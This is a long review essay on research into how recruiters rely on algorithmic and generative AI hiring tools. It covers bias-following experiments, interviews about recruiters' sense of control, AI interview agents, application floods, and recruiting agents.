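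Participants who received the reminder reported feeling more responsible, averaging 3.50 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 for those given only the description. But participants were asked whether they had checked the dashboard *because* they felt responsible under data protection law, which the other groups' instructions had never mentioned. The difference may reflect little more than people remembering what they had read. If the answers are taken at face value, participants said they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but there was no sign of extra checking in their clicks.

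This was surprising because earlier flight-simulator studies by Linda Skitka and her colleagues had found that people checked automated advice more when the experimenters made them responsible for overall performance. The Graz researchers suggest that anyone in a laboratory expects to be judged, so all three groups may already have felt some responsibility. They also point to research in which people made better decisions when they were held accountable for how they decided, but not when they were held accountable for the outcome. An employer could apply this finding by asking recruiters to explain how they reviewed a file. Experienced recruiters might react differently from students, and *Check the box!* acknowledges that they may rely less on such a system to begin with.

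### Trusting a person and following an algorithm

*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) tested 694 people in France who screen job applications. They came from a commercial survey panel, and about half had been involved in recruitment for three years or more. Each read a job description for an HR manager and two fictitious résumés, one a much better fit than the other.

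Some participants then received advice from the head of a recruitment agency, others received it from an algorithm supposedly made by a start-up called HR Predict, and a control group received none. Advice from each source favoured either the better résumé or the worse one. Everyone scored both résumés out of ten, and those who had received advice also rated its trustworthiness on a nine-point scale.

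The participants trusted the human expert more than the algorithm (7.1 against 6.6), but the algorithm's bad advice did more damage. Without advice, participants scored the better résumé 0.54 points higher on average. When the algorithm recommended the worse résumé, they scored that one 0.20 points higher. When the human expert recommended it, the better résumé still led by 0.32 points. On the paper's figures, chance is unlikely to explain this half-point difference between the two groups that received bad advice. It is less certain that recruiters generally follow algorithms more than they follow people. Switching from good advice to bad moved the gap between the résumés by 0.83 points when the advice came from the algorithm and by 0.45 when it came from the expert, and chance could account for the difference between those shifts. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that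 recruiters' lower trust in algorithms protects them from bad algorithmic advice.

A fifth of a point is a small preference, and the résumés may have been harder to tell apart than the researchers intended. In the pilot study, more than a third of participants without advice preferred the worse résumé. People who are unsure have good reason to listen to advice. More worryingly, participants who received bad advice trusted the algorithm about as much as those who received good advice, which suggests that many did not recognise the advice as bad. Participants who had used such tools at work trusted the algorithm slightly less than the others.

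This suggests that interviews with recruiters may be an unreliable guide to their ownership of decisions. A recruiter can sincerely say that she has little faith in the software and decides for herself, even though its recommendation changes her scores. She would then be claiming a decision as her own while partly misjudging what caused it.

### Following biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between opinion and conduct in their study of racial bias, *No Thoughts Just AI*. Their 528 participants were US residents from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They were not HR professionals, and the researchers did not select them for hiring experience.

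In each trial, participants had four minutes to read the résumés of five job candidates and choose three for interview. Two candidates were White, and two equally qualified candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, so every selection favoured one racial group by two to one. Participants completed one trial without advice and three with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had fixed these recommendations in advance to show no, moderate or severe bias, and had based the moderate level on tests of real language models.

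Without advice, participants chose a White majority for high-status jobs 49% of the time. When the simulated system moderately favoured White candidates, participants chose a White majority 75% of the time, almost exactly as often as the system did. This rose to 90% when the system recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group.

The headline of Norton's (2026) news article about the study, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, calls the participants recruiters. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) more accurately calls them people. The 90% is the probability of choosing a White majority, and it applies only to severe bias in high-status jobs. The participants' hiring experience made no significant difference to their choices,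 which is some reason to expect recruiters to behave similarly. But most had little or no such experience, and helping to hire a colleague once or twice is very different from screening applications for a living.

The design made the advice unusually influential. The four serious candidates were equally good, so participants could follow a recommendation without choosing a worse candidate, and they needed some way to break the tie. A recruiter with one clearly stronger applicant would have more reason to resist the advice. The result is still a concern because many real shortlists contain people who are hard to separate, and consistently favoring one group among them adds up to discrimination.

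A low opinion of the advice did not always stop it from influencing participants. When severe bias matched common stereotypes, those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average compared with their choices without advice. Their choices shifted by 49% when equally severe bias ran against stereotypes, for example by favouring only non-White candidates for high-status jobs. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them in some conditions. Wilson and colleagues interpret this as a loss of autonomy, because the advice influenced people in ways they could not reflect on. Participants who thought the recommendations unimportant would presumably have called the shortlist their own.

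As an intervention, the researchers also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and social status before the hiring task, while others took it afterwards. Those who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Like the Graz warning about errors, the test drew attention to a particular way judgement goes wrong. The Graz participants who were reminded only that the decision was theirs seem to have been unaffected.

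### Practising recruiters and language models

Experiments with working recruiters and real language models are only beginning to appear, and most of them do not examine how recruiters behave when a model advises them. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, by Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, compares the candidates that human recruiters refer with those that language models refer when told to imitate the recruiters' personal traits. This shows how closely a model can reproduce a recruiter's choices. The large field study in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* concerns software that interviews applicants.

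*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) is closer to ordinary practice. It uses data from a recruitment platform to compare gender bias when recruiters choose alone, when matching software chooses alone, and when recruiters work with the software. The lists were fairer where people deliberated more, which counts against Collins's proposal to remove people, at least for an employer that cares about fairness as well as prediction. Researchers cannot tell from platform data why a recruiter deliberated, so they still depend mainly on recruiters' own accounts of how much control they keep, such as those Surati and colleagues collected.

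## Recruiters who say they stay in control of generative AI

Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text on request, has a wider role in hiring than the software in those experiments, which recommended people. Recruiters use it to write the job description, the interview questions and the form on which interviewers score each candidate, and then to summarise what the candidate said. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals about this between September and December 2025. They overwhelmingly said they alone controlled their hiring decisions, but the researchers concluded that the tools had more influence than many of these recruiters recognised.

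### How the researchers found and questioned them

The researchers used current job advertisements on LinkedIn to identify companies that were hiring, then wrote to people who worked there. Participants had to work in recruitment or human resources, or help run a small business, and had to have used generative AI for hiring in their current job or one they had left within the previous eight months. About 7% of the people contacted expressed interest, and fewer than half of those took part. Participants had between one and 27 years of experience. Because everyone in the sample had used generative AI, the study cannot show how common its use is, and it leaves out recruiters who had refused to use it.

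Each interview took about an hour over Zoom. The interviewers asked participants how far they felt "still in control of the final decision", as opposed to being guided or constrained by the system. That wording makes it easy to claim control, since a recruiter who gives the last yes or no controls the final decision even if software wrote everything she read beforehand. But the interviewers also asked whether participants deferred to the output and checked it for errors, so they could compare the answers.

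To analyse the transcripts, the researchers began with 14 codes, or labels for passages, drawn from their research questions and earlier work. They added 67 after a close reading of two transcripts and later cut the total to 54. Their agreement in applying the codes was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One code marked a participant's belief that she kept control, and another, "Deference to AI", marked instances of trusting the tool.

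However, trust is not always deference, because a recruiter may trust a tool that she has tested. High agreement between coders doesn't show which kind of trust a passage describes. The codebook also has no code for responsibility, so the study's evidence on ownership comes mainly from what participants said about control. The paper reports its themes with words like "many" and "several" instead of counts, so it is hard to tell how many participants held a given view.

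### One candidate and the documents about her

No participant described the whole sequence that follows. It is an invented case that joins together practices from several interviews.

A recruitment director with 27 years' experience, whom the paper calls P9, described how his organisation uses AI when a recruiter and a hiring manager discuss a vacancy. Google's Gemini transcribes the conversation and sorts it into themes, and his team uses AI to produce interview questions and a rubric, the list of criteria on which interviewers score candidates. He said "we don't have to do too much beyond that". In a hypothetical case, a hiring manager at a software company complains that the last account manager struggled with one very large customer. The complaint becomes a requirement in the job description, "experience with enterprise clients", and a row in the rubric.

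One applicant has spent six years looking after mid-sized customers. The recruiter asks ChatGPT how closely her résumé matches the job description. A participant in her first year of recruiting did this too, and called the percentage "a helpful tip". ChatGPT gives the applicant 68%, partly because her résumé never mentions enterprise clients, but the recruiter interviews her anyway.

P8, a senior recruitment specialist, said she might tell her bot to summarise a candidate's experience with enterprise-level clients, then put the result in the candidate's scorecard. Another participant puts AI summaries in the file for the hiring manager, and said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to the transcript. For example, a candidate might talk at length in her interview about accounts she rescued and only briefly about one large client. If the bot summarises this as "limited enterprise experience",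 the hiring manager may compare the scorecards and reject her without checking the transcript.

The recruiter can truthfully say that he made the decision, and the requirement that counted against the applicant began with his own remark. But that remark was a complaint about one employee, and Gemini turned it into a criterion for everyone. The match score then used that criterion, and the summary left out most of what the applicant had to offer because the recruiter had asked about something else. He would probably have described each of these steps as paperwork.

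Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes decisions before anyone thinks they are making one. Their interviews support the claim that it has influence but cannot show how much, because the study has no comparison with hiring done without it. Without the software, the recruiter would have written the job description herself or reused an old one, and her own notes would also have left things out.

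Some of the contradictions the researchers find are weaker than others. One recruitment director said that an interview tool "doesn't make decisions", but used it to find everything a candidate had said about pay. Searching a transcript for a subject the recruiter has chosen is close to clerical work, so the director's claim seems fair. P9's position is harder to defend. He said "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring", yet he said that his team used it in all the functions around choosing people, "and then just a little bit in the picking".

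Recruiters also treat stages differently. One talent acquisition specialist, who asked "I'm the deciding factor, right?", claimed the whole decision as hers but kept control only of the part she thought the tool did badly. She did not trust AI to screen candidates, and still ran her own keyword searches because they found better people. Once the software had summarised an interview, though, she said "I don't have to do anything" more with it.

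### The 15% moved forward "almost blindly"

P8, a recruiter with ten years' experience, screened résumés with an AI agent, which is software that carries out a series of tasks without supervision. She said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% of candidates it approved on to an interview, since they had "passed the bot". She still felt in control, because "I am still the responsible one" and "the bot is only gonna do what I tell the bot to do". The interview guide had questions about control, so "responsible" was probably her own word.

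There is a reasonable case for believing her. She instructs the agent, her team trains every new member to use it, and she accepts responsibility for the results. People who delegate work to an assistant remain responsible for it, but nobody expects them to redo it all. The candidates she mentions also go on to an interview. If the agent has approved someone unsuitable, the interviewer will probably find out and lose an hour or so.

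The other 85% of applications have no such protection, and Surati and colleagues do not report whether P8 or anyone else reads them. If the agent's rejections are final, she will never hear about a good candidate it has turned away.

Her second reason, that the bot does only what she tells it, would be true of a knockout question, but a language model has to interpret instructions such as "find people with strong client experience". She can learn how it interprets them only by reading some of the résumés it has accepted and rejected. She may do this, but nothing the paper quotes from her suggests it.

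P8 says she owns these decisions, and setting up the agent is some evidence that she acts accordingly. But the checking that would justify her confidence is missing. Under the ICO's test, which would not bind her in the United States, configuring a tool does not count as human involvement. That is harsh on someone who configures it carefully, but it does identify the weakness in her position. P8's willingness to take the blame does not help an applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects.

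P18, a talent acquisition specialist, made a more modest claim about a tool with a similar function. Her office's internal system did the first screening and was "basically like a filter". She trusted it enough that she did not "have to necessarily double-check" whom it removed. However, the paper's appendix lists AI-led screening and candidate filtering among the functions that participants did not explicitly mention using, which is difficult to reconcile with either woman's account.

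An employer can test a tool like P8's without rereading every application. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* describes how West Monroe, a consultancy, spent six months comparing a vendor's sourcing bot with its own manual selection before using it. The bot missed candidates whom the human reviewers preferred, so West Monroe worked with the vendor to change it. Its chief people officer said the company runs similar tests twice a year. Because the comparison uses the reviewers' preferences as the standard, it would not expose their mistakes or prejudices, but it would give someone in P8's position evidence that the bot was following her instructions.

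IT Brew also cites a 2026 survey by the hiring software company Greenhouse, in which only 21% of US recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not rejecting qualified candidates. The survey and the interviews involved different people, but together they suggest that recruiters can feel in control of a process without being sure of its results.

### Company goals and faster colleagues

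Many participants first described using generative AI as a personal choice, but then described pressures that left them little choice. One senior specialist's company was setting a corporate goal for the following year that every department use AI to raise productivity, and a leader had asked everyone on her team to look for more ways to use it. Another participant said, "The company is asking us to use it." A recruitment director thought any company that didn't use AI was "gonna die". Participants also noticed colleagues closing cases faster with AI, and some had adopted it to handle a growing number of applications.

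Staff also pushed for generative AI. A chief executive in the study said a colleague had asked when the company's ChatGPT account would be ready because "we need it", and she had to ask, "do you?"

Requiring recruiters to use AI doesn't oblige them to accept what it produces. No participant is quoted as saying that pressure to use AI made her feel less responsible for a rejection. The evidence about conduct is stronger, although some of it is second-hand. P18 said that some recruiters cut corners by using AI to make a candidate's résumé more presentable before sending it to an employer, and that this backfired when the candidate didn't match the résumé at the interview. Agency recruiters have an incentive to do this because they benefit from matching more candidates to jobs, while the hiring manager has to deal with a poor match.

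Work pressure may also give software more authority without anyone intending it. Chief Talent Officer's *Set the AI influence ceiling before your tools set it for you* (2026), an opinion article for HR executives, describes a tool that first summarises résumés and then ranks them. Someone overwhelmed by applications sets a cutoff so that recruiters see only the top quarter, and later the cutoff triggers rejection emails. The article offers no data, but the sequence is plausible, and a recruiter without a firm idea of what to keep for herself would be slow to notice it. When asked what she would never give to generative AI, the participant in her first year said there was surely something, "but I cannot think of it".

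### Rubric item seven

The clearest example of lost oversight came from P9's team, which assessed candidates with an AI-generated rubric that nobody had reviewed. The interviewers had not asked about the seventh item, and someone on the team wanted to know whether they should have. P9 said the item should not have been in the rubric at all. He explained that they had overlooked it because it was neither the first question nor the last. Surati and colleagues report that the mistake led to inappropriate rankings of candidates, but they do not say whether the team rescored those candidates.

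The mistake seems to have been noticed because the interviewers had no answers to score. If they had asked about the irrelevant subject, they could have filled in every row and ranked candidates by it without noticing anything wrong. P9 said he wanted his staff to look at exactly this sort of thing. But he had also described AI-generated questions and rubrics as needing little work, and staff who share that view have no obvious reason to read as far as item seven.

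Checking a rubric also takes knowledge of the job, and some participants worried that they were not acquiring it. P18 used ChatGPT to write screening questions about technologies she did not understand. She said she would learn far more from proper training, and that for now "I'm just reading from a prompter". The participant in her first year was trying to depend less on ChatGPT because she wanted to be able to do her job without it. The chief executive no longer wanted to read résumés manually, which she compared to reading a book.

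The paper calls this *deskilling*, the loss of professional skill through reliance on a tool, and finds it most severe among junior recruiters. Its evidence for a change over time is thin, because the researchers interviewed each participant only once and didn't test anyone's skills. A first-year recruiter may never have had the skill she is supposed to be losing. A large share of the quotations on this subject and several others also come from one participant, P18.

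Participants also described learning from the software. One senior specialist can now write a lookup formula in Excel without help because ChatGPT explained why her attempts failed. P18 asks AI to explain unfamiliar technologies in plain terms, which helps her talk to candidates who might otherwise hang up on her. But an explanation that is good enough for a conversation may not be enough for her to judge whether the screening questions are the right ones.

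### The judgement recruiters keep for themselves

Participants were most confident of their own contribution when discussing whether a candidate would suit a team. A senior specialist said she knew each team's "microculture" and that AI did not. Others relied on "gut instinct" or "vibe checks", partly because they no longer trusted résumés that closely matched the advertisement. One recruiter in her second year treated bold type as a "yellow flag" that AI might have written the application.

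These judgements are more the recruiters' own than a generated rubric is, but they are difficult for anyone else to examine, and earlier research links hiring for cultural fit to bias. A talent acquisition specialist acknowledged that her bias was "so imbued in all of our hiring" and said she had mixed feelings about it. A candidate may therefore be rejected because of an AI-written criterion that no recruiter noticed, or because of a feeling that the recruiter could not explain.

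One participant, a chief executive, credited ChatGPT with correcting her judgment of a candidate. She had not wanted to hire the woman, whom someone on her team already knew. ChatGPT shortlisted the woman, who did well in the take-home tests, and the chief executive hired her. The chief executive thought it "very important" that ChatGPT was not biased. ChatGPT may be more biased than she believed, but she explained what had changed her mind, which few other participants did.

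Surati and colleagues suggest that employers use this kind of reflection as a safeguard by having recruiters explain their reasoning about a candidate before they see any AI-generated material, and by rewarding them for meaningful checks. The explanation would leave a record of the recruiter's own view, so she could then see where the software had changed it. They did not test either measure, and both would use some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

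The researchers relied on participants' own accounts. They did not observe anyone screening candidates, and they had no records of how often participants changed an AI summary or reopened a rejected application. Some participants may have exaggerated their independence, while others who routinely check the output may not have thought it worth mentioning.

### Interviews in Denmark and elsewhere

Recruiters at Jobindex, the company behind Denmark's largest job portal, also tended to assume that their software followed instructions. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) draws on interviews with 40 people, including ten Jobindex recruiters, 16 other Jobindex employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five companies. The recruiters search a database of more than 160,000 CVs and encourage suitable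 people to apply. A recommender system, which is not generative AI, first gives them a list of candidates whose CVs match the text of the job advertisement.

The interviews were about fairness, but one exercise also bears on responsibility. The interviewers asked recruiters to imagine looking for an IT manager and seeing only men in the top results. One recruiter objected that "the engine shouldn't be that way". Two others believed that the order depended only on their own search criteria. That might be roughly true of a search engine, but the recommended list appears before a recruiter has searched for anything. Like P8, these two recruiters claimed control that they may not have had.

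Kaya and Bogers add that no recruiter reflected on whether they could detect a skewed list on their own. The recruiters were asked for their general thoughts on the scenario, not that specific question, so their silence is only weak evidence of overconfidence. One of the two recruiters who believed in the search criteria proposed a sensible check, comparing the 20 people "I had chosen" with everyone available for the job. If the pool were half women and the list had 18 women, the recruiter said, "there is a problem". This recruiter treated the list as their own work and was willing to find fault with it.

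The Danish recruiters also spoke openly about their own limits. They said that an inexperienced colleague might not know which keywords to use, and that under a heavy workload they might spend less time on each job and overlook suitable people. One expected to get distracted at around the twentieth CV. The interviews call for some caution because one of the researchers worked for Jobindex, and team leaders there had chosen which recruiters he would interview, so they might have been reluctant to criticise the company's software.

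*Efficient, but Ethical?* (Grundström, Högberg and Kahrimanovic, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, reports similar answers from six people who work with AI-supported recruitment in Sweden and the United States. They worried about relying too much on automated systems and saw human involvement as one of the main protections against this. P8 would presumably agree, which shows that people can endorse "human involvement" without committing to much.

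Employers describe themselves much as individual recruiters do. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO concluded that many were probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered to talk and the ICO had not audited them, so its conclusion rests on their own accounts of their processes.

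Longer fieldwork suggests one reason why such descriptions are unreliable. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) reports on research in banking, biotechnology and recruitment, including a consumer goods company whose recruiters welcomed a tool that predicted candidates' suitability. Employees in all three fields rarely passed on the AI's output unchanged. They reinterpreted it or sometimes hid it to protect their professional standing, and how they did so depended largely on whom they had to convince. P18 wondered aloud at what point she would still be relevant. A recruiter with that worry has reason to emphasise her part in a decision when she talks to her manager, and perhaps to a researcher.

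## Application floods and software that interviews candidates

Some recruiters adopted generative AI to cope with the number of applications, but applicants can also use it to produce a tailored résumé and cover letter in seconds. This may be increasing the number of applications and making each one less informative. Some employers have responded by having software interview applicants, so that recruiters can choose from a smaller group they know more about.

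### How many people apply

Recruiters interviewed by Enhancv said that entry-level and administrative jobs typically attract several hundred applicants, according to an article on ClearanceJobs, a US job site. Customer service and remote jobs often pass 1,000 within a week, and technical jobs can pass 2,000. These figures are the impressions of 25 recruiters, who may remember their busiest vacancies best. They also describe only the present, so they cannot show how much the numbers have grown since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

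Two field experiments confirm that vacancies can attract this many people. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports 36,838 applications for one junior software engineering job. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) describes another team's analysis of 70,884 applications for 48 customer service postings in the Philippines, an average of nearly 1,500 each. But both sets of data came from recruitment companies that handle applicants in bulk, so an ordinary employer should not expect the same numbers. Neither count has an earlier one to compare it with.

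To measure growth in applications, researchers need figures from before and after applying became easier. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, had such figures for Freelancer, an online marketplace for short jobs that introduced an AI tool for writing applications. They found no large increase in applications over the following six months. They suggest that constraints in this market may have limited the number, in which case the result could have been different on job boards without them. There is good evidence that some recruiters face thousands of applications, but much less that generative AI is the reason.

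Whatever the cause, more applications leave less time to read each one. If a recruiter can spend ten hours on the first sorting for one vacancy, she has three minutes for each of 200 applications, but only 18 seconds for each of 2,000. That is slightly less than the unaided recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study took. To give each of the 2,000 three minutes, she would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

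She could also read 200 of the 2,000 applications properly and leave the rest unopened. She could then explain 200 decisions but would have nothing to tell the other 1,800 people, whereas skimming every application would let her say that she looked at everyone. The average time per applicant is the same either way, and it isn't obvious which approach involves more ownership.

### Why a tailored letter tells an employer less

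Spending more time reading an application helps only if it contains useful information. Economists call a cover letter a *signal* when employers can infer an applicant's ability from her willingness to write it. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work, and it applies only if writing the letter takes more effort for some people than for others.

Suppose a tailored letter raises a programmer's chance of winning a $200 job by ten percentage points, which makes the letter worth $20. A good programmer understands the job at once and spends $10 worth of time on the letter. A weaker one has to puzzle over the advertisement and would need $30 worth of time, so he doesn't write one. The employer can then pick out the good programmer by her letter, even if the job involves no writing. Once software writes the letters for free, both programmers send one, and the employer can no longer tell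 them apart by their letters.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect in coding jobs on Freelancer, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the worker's chance of being hired by the same amount as a $26 price cut. This was a considerable advantage, since prices in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

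After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less effort to write.

These findings come from observed applications, but Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate who loses. They modeled the market as it was before language models, when employers judged workers by price, profile and proposal, and then removed the proposals. Workers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Profiles could not replace the proposals, because visible characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the platform explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Better workers also tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage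 once employers gave more weight to price.

The simulation covers short coding jobs where an employer can hire on price, and it assumes the extreme case in which written applications become useless. It predicts a 5% fall in average wages, whereas Cui, Dias and Ye found no evidence of a change in wages or in the overall match rate on the same platform. Only the wage results are hard to reconcile, because the match rate could stay the same while different people got the jobs. Both teams agree that letters became less informative. Cui, Dias and Ye add that the consequences could be worse in markets where employers have fewer other signals.

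This problem is separate from a recruiter's lack of time. She could once defend a rejection by pointing to a careless letter, but fewer letters are careless now. Recruiters who had noticed this change told Surati and colleagues that they distrusted polished résumés, but distrust doesn't help them identify good applicants. Interviews might help, if the employer could afford to interview every applicant.

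### Software that interviews and people who judge

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested software that conducts job interviews but leaves the evaluation to people. The jobs were customer service posts in the Philippines, and Chicago Booth names the researchers' partner as PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting firm. After an initial screening, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the firm's voice agent (Anna AI), or a choice between the two. According to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, the agent told applicants it was an AI. In all three groups, a human recruiter evaluated the interview and the applicant's standardised test score, then decided whether to offer a job.

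Interviews by the agent increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%, according to the paper's abstract, as quoted in *AI-led job interviews* (2025) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 applicants interviewed by a person received an offer, 112 of every 1,000 interviewed by the agent would. The retention figure covers all applicants, including those who never got a job, so it mostly reflects the larger number who started work. Those who started seem to have been about equally likely to stay after either kind of interview.

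Professional recruiters had not predicted these gains. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the software agent. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the agent's interviews.

When Anna led the interview, recruiters in this experiment still assessed the material it gave them and reached the verdict themselves. They took about twice as long to review an interview led by the agent as one led by a person, according to eWeek. That makes sense, because someone who has just talked to an applicant already has an opinion of her, while someone working from notes must form one. Staff may still have spent less time on each applicant overall, since nobody had to conduct the interview. But the recruiters did not stop examining applicants themselves, which is what Dell'Acqua's model would predict for people who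 receive a reliable recommendation.

However, recruiters put more weight on the standardised test when the agent had led the interview. They may have had less confidence in interviews they had not conducted, or found the agent's interviews harder to tell apart. In either case, they seem to have relied more on the test score and less on their own impression of the applicant. Data on offers and retention do not measure whether they felt less responsible for the result.

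### Software that interviews and grades

The AI interviewer in Aka and colleagues' experiments also assesses the candidate. It belongs to micro1, an online recruitment platform that two of the study's four authors list as an affiliation. The interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes and covers the skills the job needs, with follow-up questions based on the candidate's answers and, for technical jobs, a short coding task. A language model then rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior". The recruiter receives these ratings, an overall score out of 100, and a link to the video and transcript.

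In one experiment, 1,108 candidates for four kinds of technical job completed the AI interview. Recruiters had a résumé and a keyword-based match score for every candidate, but they saw the interview report for only half of them. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiters had seen a report. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. Chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time.

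Recruiters who had the report used it to depart from the match score. Their shortlisted candidates scored nearly six points lower on the keyword match, but were 25 percentage points more likely to have ratings of at least "Mid-level" in all the skills assessed. These recruiters appeared to exercise independent judgement about the match score while deferring to the AI's ratings. Aka and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate what the report contained from how recruiters responded to it.

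Their other experiment used the interview in ordinary hiring for the junior software engineering job. After dropping people who had applied more than once, the researchers had 34,493 applicants. They sent 8,957 straight to a recruiter and invited the other 25,536 to an AI interview first. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. The hiring manager passed 19 finalists from the group invited to the AI interview and 12 from the group sent straight to a recruiter.

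That is a promising difference of seven people, but chance would produce one at least as large about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger after the researchers adjust for candidates' characteristics. A pass is also one manager's opinion after an interview, and the researchers did not track how anyone performed in the job. Aka and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit because résumés are least informative for junior technical roles like these.

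The recruiters did little of the selection among the 25,536 invited applicants. About 6,400 completed the interview, and 287 of those met the platform's fixed standard, which included "Mid-level" ratings in three technical skills and at least two years of relevant experience, although the job was advertised as junior. The recruiters received every application and could have chosen anyone, but they ignored the people who had not completed the interview and focused on those who had passed. If they chose only from the 287, they selected about one in eight of them, after the interview requirement and the platform's standard had eliminated the other 99% or so of applicants.

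Recruiters made better-informed decisions about those 287 people than they could have from résumés alone, because they had the AI's interview ratings. More than a fifth of the applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their résumé that the AI rated as "Not Familiar", so the interview exposed claims that a recruiter reading quickly would probably have accepted. But Aka and colleagues note that recruiters typically don't open the video or transcript, so they were usually relying on ratings they had not checked.

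An outside software developer's check gives some support for trusting those ratings. The developer read 60 transcripts and agreed with the AI on 96% of 180 skill assessments, but judged only whether a candidate had shown any proficiency at all. The standard that separated the 287 from the rest depended on the difference between "Junior" and "Mid-level", which the developer did not check. A recruiter could test that distinction by reading a few transcripts of people who narrowly failed.

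The interview also shifted work from recruiters to applicants. Aka and colleagues calculate that it would cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, but they relied on standard assumptions about batch screening and did not time the recruiters. Applicants, most of whom never got to talk with a person, spent about 4,170 hours in AI interviews, or roughly 53 hours for each hour recruiters would save.

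Three-quarters of the invited applicants did not complete the interview, and an employer could easily regard them as having rejected themselves. Aka and colleagues offer some support for this view. Five months later, 21% of those who had completed the interview and failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had not completed it. This suggests that those who dropped out were looking for work less actively.

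But in another experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different kinds of interview, including recorded ones without an interviewer. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring a recorded interview that AI would evaluate cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and it deterred the best-qualified applicants and women most. An employer that requires such an interview has therefore made a choice about who remains a candidate, even though no recruiter rejected the applicants who dropped out.

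### Agents that search, rank and send messages

Some newer products combine several of these tasks. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reserve the term "recruiting agent" for software that keeps track of a case, uses tools to gather information and adapts its next step to what it finds. They classify systems by their level of authority in the workflow: to observe, recommend, prepare or execute.

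An agent for the warehouse vacancy could work at any of these levels. With authority to recommend, it might search a database and propose 50 possible supervisors. With authority to prepare, it could also draft a message to each of them, which the recruiter would edit or approve. With authority to execute, it could send the messages itself, and the recruiter might first hear of a candidate when he replied. In all three cases she could still conduct every interview and truthfully say that she made the final decision, but her part in deciding who reached an interview would shrink at each level.

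Zhao and Wei code the authority to carry out tasks separately from the authority to make employment decisions, since a system may have one without the other. The distinction is useful for describing a product but less comforting to the people it affects, because someone who never receives a message loses the opportunity even if the agent had no power to reject him.

It is harder to find out how well such agents work. Zhao and Wei treat companies' product descriptions as evidence of design, scale or business priorities, but not as proof that a system is effective. None of the 40 works they coded establishes that an agent can safely make the final employment decision. They selected the 40 to illustrate developments in the field, so this finding does not cover every product.

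*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) tested a possible future in which an applicant's agent exchanges information with an employer's agent. The researchers compared this with a single judgement by a language model, using résumés they had built from job postings. Even when the two methods passed similar numbers of applications, they passed different ones. Some applications also passed in one run but not when the researchers repeated the same procedure.

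The résumés were artificial, so these results may not carry over to real hiring. They still make it questionable for a recruiter to claim an agent's shortlist as her own, because another run might have produced different names. A recruiter who reads a pile of résumés twice may also change her mind, but she can try to explain why. With an agent, she could at least run the search twice and look closely at anyone who appears on only one shortlist.

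### Recruiters who can ignore the recommendations

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* examines 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters could consider a recommender system's 100 suggestions before searching for themselves, or ignore them. They ignored the suggestions for 37% of the vacancies, so they evidently felt free to work without the system.

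Even when recruiters searched for candidates themselves, they did not examine everyone closely. They opened a median of 16 CVs per vacancy but contacted a median of 21 people, so in some cases they must have contacted people after seeing only the summary in the search results. A mistake of this kind does the candidate little harm, because he is only being invited to consider a job.

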